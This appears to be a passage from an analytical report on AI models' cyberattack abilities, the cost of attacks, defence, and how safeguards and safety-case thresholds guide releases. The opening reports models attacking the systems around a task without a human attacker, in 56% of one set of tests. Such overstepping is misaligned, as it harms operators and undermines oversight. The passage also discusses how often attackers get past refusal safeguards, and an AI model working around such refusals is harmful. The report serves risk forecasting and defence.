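Models can also attack without a human attacker, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. A calculation that starts with the number of attackers omits such cases. OpenAI later built tests that gave models an incentive to attack the systems around a difficult task. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, with its safeguards off, attempted this in 56% of the tests and GPT-6 Astra in none. The risk of such attacks may therefore not grow as models become more capable.

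### Evidence about skill, cost, defence and harm

Attackers now need less skill than they did in 2025. RAND found that the harder security puzzles were very difficult for novices and technical users, even with eight hours and a leading chatbot from August 2025. People with no security expertise can now solve all of these puzzles with agents. A forecaster can't infer from this how many such people want to commit crimes. RAND also points out that tests that measure only attack leave out the help defenders get from AI.

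The cost of an attempt varies much more between models than their abilities do. At AISI's prices, a 100-million-token run costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.6. But DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far than Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones, so all 70 might fail at the same place. The saving is more useful on tasks the cheaper model can already do. On tasks that DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 both solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

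The best available figure on defence comes from the security company Mandiant's investigations of real intrusions, cited in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). In 2025, attackers were inside a network for a median of 14 days before anyone detected them. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours, so it could have finished about 20 such attacks in 14 days. Agents that set off many alerts might be caught much sooner than people who move carefully. But unless defenders become much faster, many would notice an agent only after it had finished.

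Statistics on harm suggest that most attackers don't yet need an agent's best abilities. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports NCSC figures for the year to August 2026. At large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four familiar ways: phishing, misuse of valid accounts, attacks on public applications, or attacks on remote services. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks and classed 80 (about 4%) as nationally significant. Total harm probably depends heavily on a few serious attacks, which are much harder to forecast than the number of reports.

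### How soon attackers get access

According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold*, the version of Astra available to most customers helps with defensive work such as fixing code but won't write even a demonstration exploit. OpenAI planned to give less restricted access to a small group of testers first and then to more defenders.

In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around these refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for Sol. If every attempt were independent, an attacker would still have an even chance of getting at least one answer from Astra after about eight tries. A long attack needs many such answers, and OpenAI monitors accounts, so the protection is probably better than this calculation suggests. But an attacker who finds one reliable way around the refusals might be able to use it throughout an attack.

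Open-weight models have no comparable protection once someone has downloaded them. Researchers measure how far they lag behind closed models by finding an older closed model with similar scores and counting the months between the two release dates. In July 2026, AISI found that GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks and almost seven months behind on the ranges. In October, Epoch AI estimated the lag in cyber ability at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

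These estimates overlap, so they aren't evidence that the gap grew between July and October. Help Net Security quotes the NCSC's Peter Haigh as forecasting that open models comparable to Astra will appear during 2027, and both estimates are consistent with that.

A short lag in months can also mean a large difference in ability. If the best closed models' time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, a model four to seven months behind has a horizon only 36 to 55% as long as theirs. The same lag represents a larger difference when the leading models improve faster.

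Criminals may not be waiting for open models. RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (September 2026) notes that most documented criminal use of AI so far has involved closed models. Attackers evidently get past some of the safeguards. But misuse of closed models is easier to detect, so the records probably understate the use of open ones.

### Using limits to justify a release

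AI companies also use evidence of limits to decide which safeguards a model needs. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The simplest kind is an inability argument, which holds that the model is safe because it can't cause the harm in question. AISI published a template for such arguments about cyberattacks in November 2024, at a time when agents failed at most long attacks.

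An argument that a model can't cause some harm needs evidence that the harm requires certain abilities, that tests would reveal those abilities, and that the model fell well short of them. The second claim is often the weakest. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, seemed almost unable to attack networks until Singer and colleagues gave it better tools.

The pace of progress determines how long the argument will hold for future models. Suppose the best model's time horizon is a quarter of what a dangerous attack would require. It would have to double twice, which would take 16 months at AISI's November 2025 rate and about nine months at its February 2026 rate. A company that needs a year to build safeguards would finish in time only at the first rate.

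OpenAI rates its models' cyber abilities against fixed thresholds. It released the first model it treated as "High" in February 2026. In August, it said Astra's early results were strong enough that it could not rule out the "Critical" level. OpenAI could then no longer argue that the model was below that level, though it had not yet shown that the model reached it. It confirmed the Critical rating on September 1, seven months after releasing its first High model.

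The evidence for the rating was incomplete. One way to meet the threshold is to develop zero-day exploits for "many" hardened, critical systems, but OpenAI described successes against only one browser and one operating system. Irregular judged that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, yet saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI was probably still right to apply the rating early, because treating a safe model as dangerous leads to delays and refused requests, while the opposite mistake could give attackers a powerful tool.

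The rating required stronger safeguards during development as well as before release, and OpenAI delayed parts of both. It then argued that these safeguards made the risk low enough to release the model. A developer of open-weight models can't rely on that argument for long, because users can remove the safeguards. One of the few arguments left is that the model lacks the dangerous capabilities, and that becomes harder to argue as models improve.

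Murray and colleagues object that a company that adds safeguards when a test score passes a threshold has not estimated the risk, so it can't say how much the safeguards reduce it or whether they are enough. The objection is fair, but their own estimates are too uncertain to replace thresholds yet, and a threshold at least commits a company to act before the damage is measurable.

### Will the remaining limits last?

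AISI has made the strongest case that these limits won't last. After the Zero Energy tests, it said there was no evidence that the acceleration in cyber abilities would slow down, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. Irregular had also warned against treating limits as stable. The record since 2024 supports both, since models have succeeded at long attacks, against industrial targets and against a hardened network in quick succession.

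However, none of these tests included a security team. There is the least evidence of progress on the limits that matter most for an attack on a well-defended company, such as poor evasion. A lack of evidence for a slowdown is also weaker than evidence that progress will continue, especially when some of the tests that would reveal a slowdown are now too easy for the best models.

The NCSC emphasises defence more. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, says AI has exposed gaps left by years of neglected systems and missing basic protections. Haigh argues that the tools and standards needed to resist AI-powered attacks already exist and only the urgency is new. AISI agrees that test results don't translate directly into successful attacks. Mathur quotes it as saying that attackers must still get around safeguards, find a way in and avoid or outpace the defenders.

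This view is compatible with very rapid progress in AI, and it isn't necessarily reassuring. If harm depends mainly on defence, it will fall only as fast as organisations improve their security, and many still take months to install security fixes. Most incidents still come through four familiar routes, which also shows how slowly basic security changes.

AISI has been more cautious about the future than its December statement alone suggests. In May, it said its evidence could not show how the pace of progress would change, when models would reach a particular ability, or how they would perform against real, defended systems. Murray and colleagues are similarly cautious about the size of the harm. Zero Energy has since partly answered the question about ability, but it provides no evidence about a defended network.

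These views differ mainly on how well the models' capabilities predict future harm, and less on the capabilities themselves. A forecaster can accept that most technical limits will be short-lived and still be very unsure how much damage will follow. In practice, the views differ on how long a current limit should count as protection. Given the errors of the past year, relying on one for more than a few months without testing newer models, including open ones, would be risky.
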